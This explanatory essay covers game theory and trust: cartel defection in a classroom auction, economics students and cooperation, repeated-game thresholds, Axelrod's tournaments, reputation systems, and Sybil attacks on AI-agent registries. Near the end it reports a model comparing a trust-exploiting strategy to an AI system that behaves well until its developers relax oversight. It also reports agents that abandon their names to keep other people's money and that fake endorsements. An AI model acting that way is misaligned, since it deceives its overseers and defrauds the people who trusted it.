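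One commenter gave examples from a book about cartels of the 1980s and 1990s. Archer Daniels Midland, an American food-processing company, built far more capacity for making lysine, an amino acid, than it needed. It left part of this capacity idle so that it could flood the market and start a price war if another cartel member sold more than its quota. Other cartels pooled their revenue and had auditors check the figures. Cartels would hardly go to such expense if their members had no temptation to cheat, so the auction is realistic in that respect. But it can't show how often real cartels collapse, because the students had no way to punish anyone.

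Another defense, that models simplify on purpose and Hamermesh surely knew what he had left out, is a fair defense of the claim that Ashley's bid paid better than keeping the agreement. It is a weaker defense of the applause, which was for a real person who had broken a real agreement. Murphy asks whether Hamermesh tips at a restaurant on a road trip when he is unlikely to return within a year. If he does, then by his own standard he doesn't understand restaurant pricing. Most people who tip in such places know they could keep the money.

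Murphy also thinks Hamermesh was inconsistent. If everyone should pursue their narrow self-interest, the class should have scolded Ashley, because each student benefits when others feel guilty about defecting. On this view, the students who booed understood the game quite well.

A better reason to praise Ashley is that she disrupted a price-fixing agreement. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, pass on a reader's suggestion to replace the word "cooperation" with "conspiracy", which makes someone who refuses to cooperate look more like a whistle-blower. But Ashley barely helped the seller, who received five cents instead of one for his $20 bill.

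### A case with nothing left out

For the argument on the board to settle what Ashley should have done, the payoffs would have to include everything she cared about, such as her promise and her later dealings with the others. Yudkowsky designed his game against the paperclip machine, in *The True Prisoner’s Dilemma*, to meet this condition. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and only a certain substance can cure it. Humans can produce the substance only by working with the machine, which comes from another universe and wants the substance for making paperclips. Each side can either cooperate or seize an extra share, which destroys some of the supply:

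| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | no lives saved, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion lives saved, no paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

The two sides meet only once. The humans can't offer the machine paperclips or threaten to destroy any, because it cares only about those in its own universe. All things considered, most people would rather save the third billion than let the machine have two paperclips. Ashley's situation differed in almost every respect, since she had made an agreement with people who would mind if she broke it and might meet her again.

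Even here, if both sides reason the same way and defect, one billion people live, when two billion would have lived had both cooperated. When a reader agreed that humans should defect, Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't said he would defect.

The economist Robin Hanson said that most textbooks and lecturers correctly explain that the payoffs include everything a player cares about, but students mostly misunderstand this however often they hear it. He would still begin an introductory course with the prison story, because students need a simple and vivid example first. That seems sensible, but it also gives teachers a reason to be careful about praising someone who defects for cash.

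### Does studying economics make people defect?

Barta concluded that Hamermesh's students had learned the wrong lesson. Frank and colleagues had the same worry in 1993. Across their 267 games, with and without promises, economics majors defected 60.4 percent of the time and other students 38.8 percent. The difference was still about 17 percentage points after they adjusted for sex, year of study and the rules on talking.

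To test whether economics students defect more because they expect others to, Frank and colleagues asked students what they would do if they were certain their partner would cooperate. In an upper-level economics course, 18 of 31 students (58 percent) said they would defect, compared with 34 percent of students from other fields, so pessimism about the partner can't explain the gap.

It is harder to tell whether the courses caused it, since less cooperative people may choose economics in the first place. In the games without promises, non-economists in their first two years defected 53.7 percent of the time, and older ones 40.2 percent. For economics majors, the figures were 73.7 and 70.0 percent. Perhaps economics courses held back a change that other students go through, but the older students were different people, who may never have resembled the younger ones.

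The game is also a flawed test of honesty, because students who have learned in class that defecting is the correct answer may give that answer as they would in an exam, without becoming any less honest elsewhere. Yezer and colleagues therefore tested what students did when they didn't know anyone was studying them. In each of 64 upper-level classes at George Washington University, they left an unsealed, stamped and addressed envelope containing ten $1 bills and a note saying that the money was repayment of a loan. Finders returned 18 of the 32 envelopes from economics classes and 10 of the 32 from other classes.

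This difference was significant only at the 10 percent level, and some envelopes may have stayed there until the next class came in. Returning a stranger's money is also different from keeping an agreement with a rival. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat play in a classroom game as a measure of character. Yezer and colleagues surveyed students in introductory courses, who on average put their chance of returning a lost $100 at 68 percent, but only 44 percent of the envelopes came back.

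Hamermesh (2011), in *The Morality of Economists*, cited the experiment as showing that learning economics does not make people act less charitably. That goes too far, because Yezer and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the courses from differences between the students who chose them.

More recent studies follow the same students over time. *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2024) compared four intermediate microeconomics courses with a nutrition course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. At the beginning and end of the semester, 207 students played games for real money and guessed how others would play. The economics courses had no discernible effect on how selfish the students were or how selfish they expected others to be. *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi, 2024) reports that the economics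 students were slightly less generous when the semester began, which suggests that the difference came from who chose economics.

A whole degree may affect students more than a semester does. In *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?*, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) followed more than 900 students in three successive cohorts of a business and economics program. The students became less prosocial (less concerned with benefiting others) relative to comparable students. Younger students changed more, and the effect varied between majors such as accounting, finance and economics. Because the program combined business with economics, the result doesn't show that game theory was responsible.

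In a laboratory experiment, Ifcher and Zarghamee avoided the problem of students choosing their own subject by giving brief economics lessons to randomly chosen participants. Participants played several games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and *The Rapid Evolution of Homo Economicus* (2016) reports that the lessons increased self-interested behavior. Together with the Amherst results, this suggests that a short lesson can change how people play soon afterwards without making them more selfish months later. Hamermesh's applause may well have lowered trust in the next classroom auction, but it probably didn't turn many of his 500 students into people who break their word.

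## When does repeating the game make it pay to keep faith?

Ashley and her partners bid only once. If the same eight students met for the auction every week, a student tempted to outbid the others would have to weigh one large win against a share of every later win. Game theorists call these situations *repeated games*, in which the same players play the same game again and again and see each other's past moves.

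Suppose two players repeat the game in Kuipers's table, where T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. After each round, the game continues with probability δ and otherwise ends. It lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds if δ is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. Impatience also lowers δ, because later payoffs are then worth less to the players. A company that can earn 10 percent interest between deals values the next deal's profit at 1/1.1, or about 91 percent, of the same profit today.

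### How much future is enough?

Suppose your partner uses a strategy called *grim trigger*, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. If you always cooperate, you get R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If you defect, you get T now and at best P in every later round, which is worth

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is therefore at least as good if

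R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

R ≥ T(1 − δ) + δP,

and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the table's payoffs, this threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. If δ is at least 1/2 and both players use grim trigger, neither can gain by defecting. The threat is also credible, because once each player expects the other to defect forever, neither gains by cooperating.

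*Tit-for-tat* is a milder strategy. It starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. You can therefore defect once, cooperate while your partner retaliates, and be back on good terms in the round after that. This brings you T and then S, where steady cooperation would have brought R twice. The detour doesn't pay if

R + δR ≥ T + δS, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

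For the payoffs in the table, this is 2/3. If δ is 0.6, always cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is worth 7.5 and defecting forever is worth 6.5, but defecting in every other round is worth 7.8. So at this δ, always cooperating is a best response to grim trigger but not to tit-for-tat.

Retaliation can also leave the player who retaliates worse off. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects, they then take turns defecting and average 2.5 each per round. When δ is above 2/3, the victim of the first defection would do better to ignore it and go back to getting 3. This makes a patient player's threat to retaliate less convincing.

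### A weekly auction

Suppose that Hamermesh's eight students repeat the auction every week and that tied winners pay once. If they all keep bidding one cent, each gets about $2.50 a week. A student who bids two cents gets $19.98 that week, but makes no further profit if everyone then bids $20 forever. Keeping the agreement pays if 2.49875/(1 − δ) ≥ 19.98, which requires a δ of at least about 0.875. With only two students, each gets about $10 a week, and a δ of about 0.5 is enough.

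*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, shows that collusion between n companies that share a market equally can last if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, so the companies must expect at least as many rounds as there are companies.

A larger group needs more later auctions to make keeping the agreement worthwhile, because a student who breaks it gains more at once and loses less in each auction that follows. With two students, breaking the agreement brings an extra $9.99 and costs about $10 in each later auction, so one later auction cancels the gain. With eight, it brings an extra $17.48 but costs only $2.50 per later auction, so it takes seven to cancel the gain.

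The member with the smallest share is the most likely to cheat. In Ivaldi and colleagues' formula, a company with share s keeps cooperating only if δ ≥ 1 − s, so a student who received 5 percent of the profit would need a δ of at least 0.95. Taking turns to win doesn't solve this, because the student who won last week has to wait longest for another turn and will wait only if δ is about 0.91 or more.

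Ivaldi and colleagues write that companies in such an arrangement trust each other, but "if one of them deviates, trust vanishes". The resulting price war also hurts the seven students who kept their word. Companies can sometimes retaliate more narrowly. In one European case, shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with a particular rival's ships. Bidders in a sealed auction can't single out a rival this way, because a high bid takes the prize away from everyone else.

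### Why players may still defect

Repetition makes many outcomes possible besides cooperation. According to the *folk theorem*, which game theorists knew before anyone published it, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than they could guarantee themselves. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version for two players in which carrying out threats to punish deviation is always in the players' interest, and extends it to larger groups under an additional condition.

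With the payoffs in the table, a player can guarantee at least 1 per round by always defecting. Steady cooperation, which gives each player 3, can therefore be an equilibrium. But so can an arrangement in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only every second round. The other player then averages 4 and the exploited player 1.5, who accepts this because refusing would bring only 1 per round.

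Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however large δ is. If your partner will defect whatever you do, cooperating lowers your payoff by 1 in that round and changes nothing later. Whether you should cooperate therefore depends on what you expect your partner to do.

Suppose you think your partner uses grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. You can either use grim trigger yourself or always defect. Against a grim-trigger partner, cooperating is worth (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) more than always defecting. Against a constant defector, it costs you 1 in the first round. The two balance when p = (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1):

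| δ | Expected number of rounds | Lowest p at which cooperating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6% |

When enough rounds lie ahead, confidence in your partner is a reason to cooperate, though it wasn't in the one-shot game. The more rounds remain, the less confidence you need.

*Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2010) deals with games in which neither player knows how much the other values the future. To cooperate, you must think it likely that your partner is patient enough, that your partner thinks the same of you, and so on.

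### A known last round

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's example of two neighboring farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer whose corn ripens later would have to help first and expects nothing in return once the neighbor's harvest is in. Both therefore work alone and lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

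The same reasoning can rule out cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if both players know which round is the last. Suppose they will play exactly ten rounds. In round 10, there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. In round 9, both know that they will defect in round 10 whatever they do now, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Game theorists call this *backward induction*, and it applies equally to a game of a thousand rounds.

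In experiments, however, people often cooperate for much of such a game. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that self-interested players can do so if one of them slightly doubts that the other is self-interested. Suppose Rose, who swapped caps with Bill earlier, thinks there is a small chance, q, that he can only play tit-for-tat. In fact, he cares only about his own total payoff.

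If Bill departs from tit-for-tat, Rose learns that he is calculating. Backward induction then applies to the rest of the game, and both defect to the end. Bill would therefore get T at most once, whereas continuing to imitate tit-for-tat preserves the chance of many more rounds of mutual cooperation. So while enough rounds remain, he behaves exactly like someone who would never defect first, and Rose can do well by cooperating with him.

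Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has a limit that depends on q and the payoffs, but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs in the table, Bill certainly sticks to tit-for-tat while more than 6/q + 2 rounds remain. That is 62 rounds if q is 10 percent and 602 if it is 1 percent. In a game of 10,000 rounds, he therefore plays tit-for-tat for at least the first 9,398 even if q is only 1 percent. These limits are cautious, and Kreps and colleagues mention a case in which defection should occur only in the last round.

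Even if Rose knows that Bill is calculating, he keeps up the act as long as he isn't sure that she knows, because he hopes to deceive her. She pretends to be deceived because she benefits too.

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this explanation in the laboratory and found that it predicted behavior well. But although Rose's suspicion that Bill might be a tit-for-tat player leads to cooperation, a different suspicion might not. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that changing what a player might irrationally do can support any outcome the folk theorem allows, even when the probability of irrationality is tiny.

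Uncertainty about when the game will end can also help. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation becomes possible in a game of limited length if the number of rounds is even slightly short of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

### Mistakes and hidden moves

Under grim trigger, a single mistaken defection ends cooperation forever. If each player defects by mistake 1 percent of the time, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one mistake within 50 rounds.

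Two tit-for-tat players do better, but not by much. After one mistake, they take turns defecting. Another mistake may return them to cooperation or lead both to defect. However rare the mistakes are, in a long enough game the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes and average 2.25, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

A player can avoid such feuds by sometimes overlooking a defection, a strategy known as *generous tit-for-tat*. But in a long game, a partner gains by defecting if the player overlooks more than a third of defections. A partner who defects once gains 2 in that round and loses 3 in the next if the player retaliates.

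People seem to become more forgiving or slower to punish when moves are sometimes made in error. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments, describes one in which the computer reversed some of the players' choices, one in eight in most sessions. Players could see the altered moves but not what their partners had intended. Many waited for two or three defections before retaliating, or returned to cooperation after a period of punishment. Forgiving or slow-to-punish strategies accounted for 74 percent of play, compared with 47 percent when there were no errors.

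Cooperating is harder when players can't see each other's moves at all. In another experiment in the survey, partners learned only whether their joint project had succeeded, which was more likely if both had worked hard. To keep each other honest, they had to punish failure even when they believed nobody had cheated, since otherwise anyone could slack off and blame bad luck. Many people began by cooperating, but far fewer pairs were still doing so in the last round.

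### The fame of tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat's reputation comes largely from two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran and described in 1980. He invited people to submit programs for playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the one with the highest average payoff won. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat won both the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 63. Entrants to the second tournament knew the result of the first but not how long each game would last.

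Axelrod concluded that a successful strategy should never defect first, should retaliate and then forgive, should be simple, and should not try to outdo its partner. Tit-for-tat can't outscore its partner in any single game, because it defects only after its partner has, but it won overall by scoring well with nearly everyone.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving programs to run on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. The results varied because some programs made random choices. Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the time. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won 31 percent of the time, so it might have won the original tournament with different random numbers. It mostly behaved like tit-for-tat, but it could break out of a cycle of retaliation, and it stopped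 cooperating with partners that seemed hostile or random.

Tit-for-tat also benefited from the programs it played against. The average program cooperated in 75 percent of its moves, partly because many entrants had designed theirs to cooperate with tit-for-tat. When Knight and colleagues added a 1 percent chance of error, tit-for-tat dropped below Borufsen's program, which came only tenth. In an error-free tournament with 272 programs, Borufsen's was the best of the original entries, in 16th place. Most of the programs above it were ones researchers had trained by computer, which cooperated with one another but took advantage of weaker opponents.

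Axelrod's other evidence needs a similar correction. In a well-known simulation, he let successful strategies become more common over time, and cooperation flourished. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, pointed out that Axelrod allowed only certain strategies, and that universal defection was not an equilibrium among them. In Nachbar's simulations, which kept the equilibria of the original game, partial cooperation could last a long time, but defectors eventually wiped it out.

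As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, Press and Dyson proved in 2012 that a player who remembers only the previous round can impose a fixed relationship between the two players' average payoffs. Such a player can practice *extortion*, ensuring that any gain it makes above P is several times its partner's.

For example, one extortioner in the standard game cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only the partner defected, 7/26 after only the extortioner defected, and 0 after mutual defection. In a long game, the extortioner's average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as the partner's does, whatever the partner does. A partner who always cooperates averages 1.91, and the extortioner averages 3.73. The partner can punish the extortioner by defecting, but this also lowers the partner's own payoff.

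Extortion works best on someone who gives in. Two extortioners end up defecting against each other, as do an extortioner and a tit-for-tat player. When Knight and colleagues added strategies of Press and Dyson's type to Axelrod's tournament field, a generous one came first and the others were scattered through the rankings. But *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortionate programs earned more than generous ones against human players when the game was long enough and people knew they were facing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. People may be less willing to punish a program they think will never change.

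### What people do

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices. Most of the experiments used repeated games in which a fixed probability determined whether another round followed. A few used one-shot games. After each game, participants usually moved on to a new partner, so they could learn how the game worked. The table gives Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates of how many people would cooperate in the first round if T were 4 and the other payoffs were as in Kuipers's table:

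| δ | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

At first, the chance of future rounds made little difference. This may be why experiments in the 1970s and 1980s, in which people played only one repeated game under each set of conditions, found modest effects. With practice, people learned to cooperate when more rounds were likely and to defect when they were unlikely.

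In the seventh game, 49 percent of people cooperated in the first round if δ was high enough for grim trigger to work, and 14 percent if it was not. So the theory is right that cooperation needs a high enough chance of further rounds, but even then about half the people defected. About 73 percent of the participants came from studies that Dal Bó or Fréchette had worked on, but the two got the same main results from other researchers' data.

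The payoffs help to explain the failures. People cooperated less when the temptation was larger, as the formula for grim trigger implies. They also cooperated less when S, the payoff for being the only one to cooperate, was lower, although S isn't in that formula. In one experiment with 20 people, δ was 0.75 and the payoffs were equivalent to those in Kuipers's table with S lowered from 0 to −15. Grim trigger still needed a δ of only 0.5, but very few people cooperated. To make cooperating worthwhile, they would have had to be at least 80 percent sure that their partner was using grim trigger. In another experiment, where being 5 percent sure was enough, 86 percent of people cooperated.

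People also learned from their partners how much to trust others. Someone whose last partner had begun by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next game, even though the next partner was usually a different person. Early experience could therefore push a group toward cooperation or defection even if the payoffs stayed the same.

Most participants always defected, used grim trigger or played tit-for-tat. Hardly anyone cooperated unconditionally. In one of the studies, most people gave "earning the most points in the long run" as their reason for cooperating. Generosity in a separate game, where people could give money to a stranger, predicted who cooperated only when the future was too short. Similarly, Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* found that economics majors cooperated less than others only when cooperation was not an equilibrium.

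Reuben and Suetens, whose experiment Dal Bó and Fréchette discuss, tested more directly whether players cooperated out of strategy or goodwill. They let players choose one move in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. Players cooperated less if it was the last, and even those who knew that their partner was cooperating in the last round seldom cooperated in return.

Most of these players were trustworthy in a limited sense, because they kept faith to protect later gains. That would have been enough for Russell Hardin, but Kuipers considers such results too fragile to rely on. The incentive also weakens when people seldom meet the same partner again. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that cooperation among language models fell sharply when their partners varied.

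An unusually large temptation can also end cooperation. In the standard game with a δ of 0.9, a player who defects against grim trigger gives up future gains worth 18. If betrayal in one round brings over 18 more than the reward for cooperating, a player who cares only about the total will defect, even after years of cooperating. A swindler can exploit this by honoring many small deals and then disappearing with the payment for a large one. To judge whether such a partner will keep faith, you need to know how much they stand to lose as well as how they have behaved.

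## How can agents trust partners they have not met before?

An agent's *reputation* is information about its past conduct that reaches partners who have not dealt with it before. Reputation can deter an agent from betraying a partner it will never meet again, because its next partner may hear about the betrayal.

### Help from a third party

Suppose Carla sees Ana help Ben and later helps Ana because of it. Ben never has to repay Ana. Biologists call this *indirect reciprocity*.

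*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models indirect reciprocity with a game in which one player can give up an amount c to give another player a larger benefit b. If two players each make this choice about the other, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Every player has an *image score*, which starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps someone and falls by one when the player refuses. Discriminating players help only those whose score is high enough.

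One simulation had 100 players, with b set to ten times c. Each player had 2.5 encounters per generation on average and hardly ever met the same partner twice. Players who earned more left more offspring with the same strategy. After 166 generations, every player helped anyone whose score was zero or higher.

A simpler version shows when helping pays. Your score is now good if you helped the last time you were a donor and bad if you refused. Discriminators refuse to help players they know to have a bad score, but help those they know nothing about. Let q be the chance that a player knows a partner's score. If everyone else discriminates, helping costs you c now and protects your score until your next turn as a donor. In a long game, you need help once, on average, before that turn comes. Your good score makes a difference only if the donor knows it, so it is worth qb. Helping therefore pays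 if

qb > c, or q > c/b.

In Holt and Capra's card game, a student who played black instead of red gave up $2 to give their partner $3. If students changed partners after every round, playing black would pay only if they knew more than two thirds of their partners' records. When a black card gave the partner $8, knowing a quarter would have been enough.

If the game may end soon, the average number of rounds must also exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With b at $8 and c at $2, the average must exceed 3 rounds if players know half of their partners' scores, and 11 if they know 30 percent.

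News about how agents have behaved spreads less well in larger groups, and cooperation is less common there. When about ten onlookers saw each encounter, cooperative strategies made up 90 percent of the population in groups of 20, 47 percent in groups of 50 and 18 percent in groups of 100.

Cooperation also broke down from time to time when Nowak and Sigmund let new strategies appear at random. While everyone is helping, unconditional helpers do just as well as discriminators, and their numbers can grow by chance. Defectors can spread once too few discriminators remain, so indirect reciprocity depends on having enough players who refuse to help defectors.

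### When refusing is the right thing to do

Image scoring discourages people from refusing to help defectors. If Carla turns down a known defector, she loses a point, just as she would if she refused out of greed. If a good score is worth more to her than c, she does better by helping the defector.

The economist Robert Sugden's *standing* rule fixes this. As *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes it, everyone starts in good standing and loses it by failing to help someone in good standing. Refusing to help someone who has lost good standing doesn't damage one's own. Ohtsuki and Iwasa compared several rules for updating reputations and found that standing rules did better than scoring in most cases.

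But standing requires more information. To judge Carla's refusal, you need to know whether the person she refused was in good standing at the time, which depends on whom that person had refused, and so on.

The difficulty also arises in Kuipers's table, where cooperating instead of defecting lowers your payoff by 2 if your partner cooperates and by 1 if your partner defects. Suppose your record shows only your own past moves. To make you cooperate with a good partner, a clean record must be worth more than 2 to you. But then you will also cooperate with known defectors to keep your record clean, so nobody punishes them. Wolitzky's survey of the theory, *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), reports that with such records, constant defection is the only equilibrium in which each player would do strictly worse by changing strategy.

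Records of what both an agent and its past partners did are enough to support cooperation among patient agents. Another solution is to let agents walk away from a deal instead of defecting. An agent gains nothing by walking away from a partner who would have cooperated, so others have no reason to mistake walking away for greed. As a result, simple records that leave out the partners' actions work much better.

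### Communities without records

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if people know only what has happened to them personally. Everyone starts by cooperating, and anyone who meets a defector defects against everybody from then on. If you cheat one stranger, that stranger cheats the next, and the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, then grows more slowly as fewer cooperators remain. Before long, your own partners are defecting against you, so if you care enough about future payoffs, you do better by cooperating.

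This strategy punishes the innocent along with the guilty, and a single mistake can set it off. Wolitzky describes modified versions that survive rare mistakes by restarting cooperation from time to time. But he and Takuo Sugaya proved that no strategy can sustain cooperation in a large anonymous population if each person has even a small chance of being someone who always defects. If that chance is 1 percent in a population of 1,000, about ten people will always defect, and one more defector changes so little that a calculating player can defect almost without consequence.

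Recognizing one another isn't enough if people rarely meet the same partner twice, because each encounter reveals the conduct of only one person. Gossip can solve this if partners tell each other what they think of everyone else before they play, because they then learn about the whole group from each meeting. Earlier, Kandori showed that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if its members carry labels, such as a reputation, a membership or a license, and update them systematically.

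Reputation systems still depend on honest reports. On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other, and sellers often answered a bad rating with one of their own, which could discourage a cheated buyer from complaining. In 2008, eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers bad ratings, probably for this reason.

### What it costs to check

Finding out whether a partner has cooperated can take effort. A buyer may need to test whether goods are genuine. A customer who takes a shopping program's advice may not know whether the program recommended a product because it was suitable or because the seller would profit.

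*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) studies repeated games in which checking a partner's move lowers a player's payoff. A player using the paper's trusting strategy starts with tit-for-tat and checks every move. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set number, the player always cooperates and checks only occasionally, returning to tit-for-tat if a check reveals a defection.

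In the paper's standard case, T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. The game lasts 50 rounds, and each check subtracts 0.25 from a player's payoff. The trusting player checks the first three rounds and then about one in four. Two tit-for-tat players check every round, which reduces each player's payoff by 12.5, from 50 to 37.5. Two trusting players lose about 3.7 each to checks and end with 46.3.

Han and colleagues then simulated 100 players who tended to copy whoever was doing better. The trusting strategy was the most common when checking cost up to about 30 percent as much as cooperating, though tit-for-tat also did well when checking was free. When the cost of checking was high, players who always defected dominated.

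The simulation also included a strategy for exploiting trust, which cooperates until the partner stops checking every move and then always defects. Against a partner who checks one round in four, its defection goes undetected for about four rounds. By Han and colleagues' formulas, it earns about 10 over the whole game, far less than the 46.3 it could have earned by being honest. If the partner checks only one round in 25, the exploiter earns about 45, close to the 49 that two honest players would get, and the partner loses more than 25.

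Trusting too much can therefore be worse than never trusting. When checks reduced payoffs only slightly but trusting players made few of them, adding the trust-based strategies lowered cooperation. In games of about 20 rounds with very high stakes, exploiters became by far the most common type. Longer relationships gave trusting players time to recover from being exploited. The exploiters knew exactly when their partner would start checking less often, which real exploiters may not know.

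*The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to other games. The trusting strategy was also common in the Stag Hunt and in the Snowdrift game, in which each player would rather do all the work than have nobody do it. But trust raised cooperation mainly where the temptation to defect was high. In the Stag Hunt, it made little difference unless players made mistakes, because players who always cooperated did well without giving up some of their payoff to check on their partners.

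Mistakes made trust more useful, up to a point. A trusting player misses many accidental defections and so avoids the cycles of retaliation that tit-for-tat players fall into. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust helped most when players made mistakes 2 to 3 percent of the time. When players checked about one round in 25 instead of one in four, cooperation increased in the other two games but fell in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

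Perret and colleagues compare the exploiting strategy to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight. The comparison is reasonable, but the model can't yet show how often to audit such a system, because its players never adjust how often they check or how much evidence they need, and they never regain trust once they lose it.

### When a new name costs nothing

A bad record does not deter agents who can discard it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) examines online communities in which anyone can return under a new name. In its model, randomly paired strangers play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but nobody can tell a cheat with a new name from a genuine newcomer.

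If newcomers are treated as well as everyone else, an agent can cheat, change its name and cheat again. The remedy is to require newcomers to cooperate with established members, even though those members sometimes defect against them. An established member who cheats gains 1, but then has to return as a newcomer and loses 2 each time an established member defects against it. If agents usually stay for a long time, defecting against newcomers about half the time is enough to deter cheating.

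This lowers each person's total payoff by about half a point over their time in the community. If a tenth of the members are replaced each round, the average payoff is about 0.95 per round, compared with 1 for full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that a large community in which people occasionally make mistakes can't do significantly better. Established members must be better off than newcomers, or they would have no reason to keep their names.

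Some real communities have given newcomers worse terms than established members. eBay sellers might wait for a newcomer's check to clear before shipping, but ship to established buyers immediately. When people traded cards for the game *Magic*, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first.

A community could charge an entry fee instead, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out honest people who are poor. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person a single permanent pseudonym per community. You would seal your pseudonym in an envelope with carbon paper and sign the outside. An official would check that you had not applied before and then sign the envelope, and the carbon paper would copy the official's signature onto the paper inside. You could then prove that your pseudonym was your only one, and even the official would not know what it was. Encryption can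 do the same job electronically.

### What does a software agent's reputation belong to?

This scheme relies on each person having one true identity that an official can check. A software agent has no obvious equivalent. Its owner can rename it, run a thousand copies or wipe its memory. Retraining can change how it behaves while its name and rating stay the same. A new copy may be as reliable as the original but have no record. You might reasonably judge the copy by the original's record if you knew that both ran the same code, but their owners may have given them different instructions.

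*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that methods for proving that an account belongs to a unique human don't carry over to agents, because they depend on bodies or social ties, whereas an agent's abilities can be copied for almost nothing. No current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyzes the incentive this creates. An agent that holds other people's money can take it, abandon its name and build a new reputation. If it holds $500 and an equally good reputation costs $50 to build, it gains $450.

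When new identities are easy to create, a good record is also easy to fake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that registers many others and has them all endorse it. Computer scientists call this a *Sybil attack*, and a system that only counts endorsements has no defense against it.

These problems have already appeared in practice. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. Its registries have been running on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026). One registry holds the agents' identities, another holds feedback about them, and a third lets agents request independent verification of their work. Anyone can register, and feedback rarely comes with evidence that the reviewer ever dealt with the agent.

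*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined the registries on Ethereum and two other blockchains, Base and BSC. Most of the registered identities were placeholders, not working agents, and the study found widespread signs of Sybil attacks on all three blockchains. Fabricating a reputation took only one piece of feedback, which cost about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. At these prices, newcomers have no reason to earn a reputation gradually, because they can buy the appearance of experience.

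Some services calculate their own scores for agents. Helixa, for example, does this instead of using the average rating on Base, but this protects only the people who use Helixa. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends that the standard itself group reviewers who share a source of funds and limit how much each group can affect a score.

*AgentValve* proposes limiting the damage instead. Honest agents would decide how much to risk on others, and a cheat could not raise that amount by creating more identities. Lending between neighbors can work in a similar way. Wolitzky describes a study of two shantytowns in Lima, Peru, where friends could vouch for a borrower, and the weakest relationship in the chain between borrower and lender limited how much the chain could support. Inventing friends who know only the borrower would not increase the amount available to borrow.

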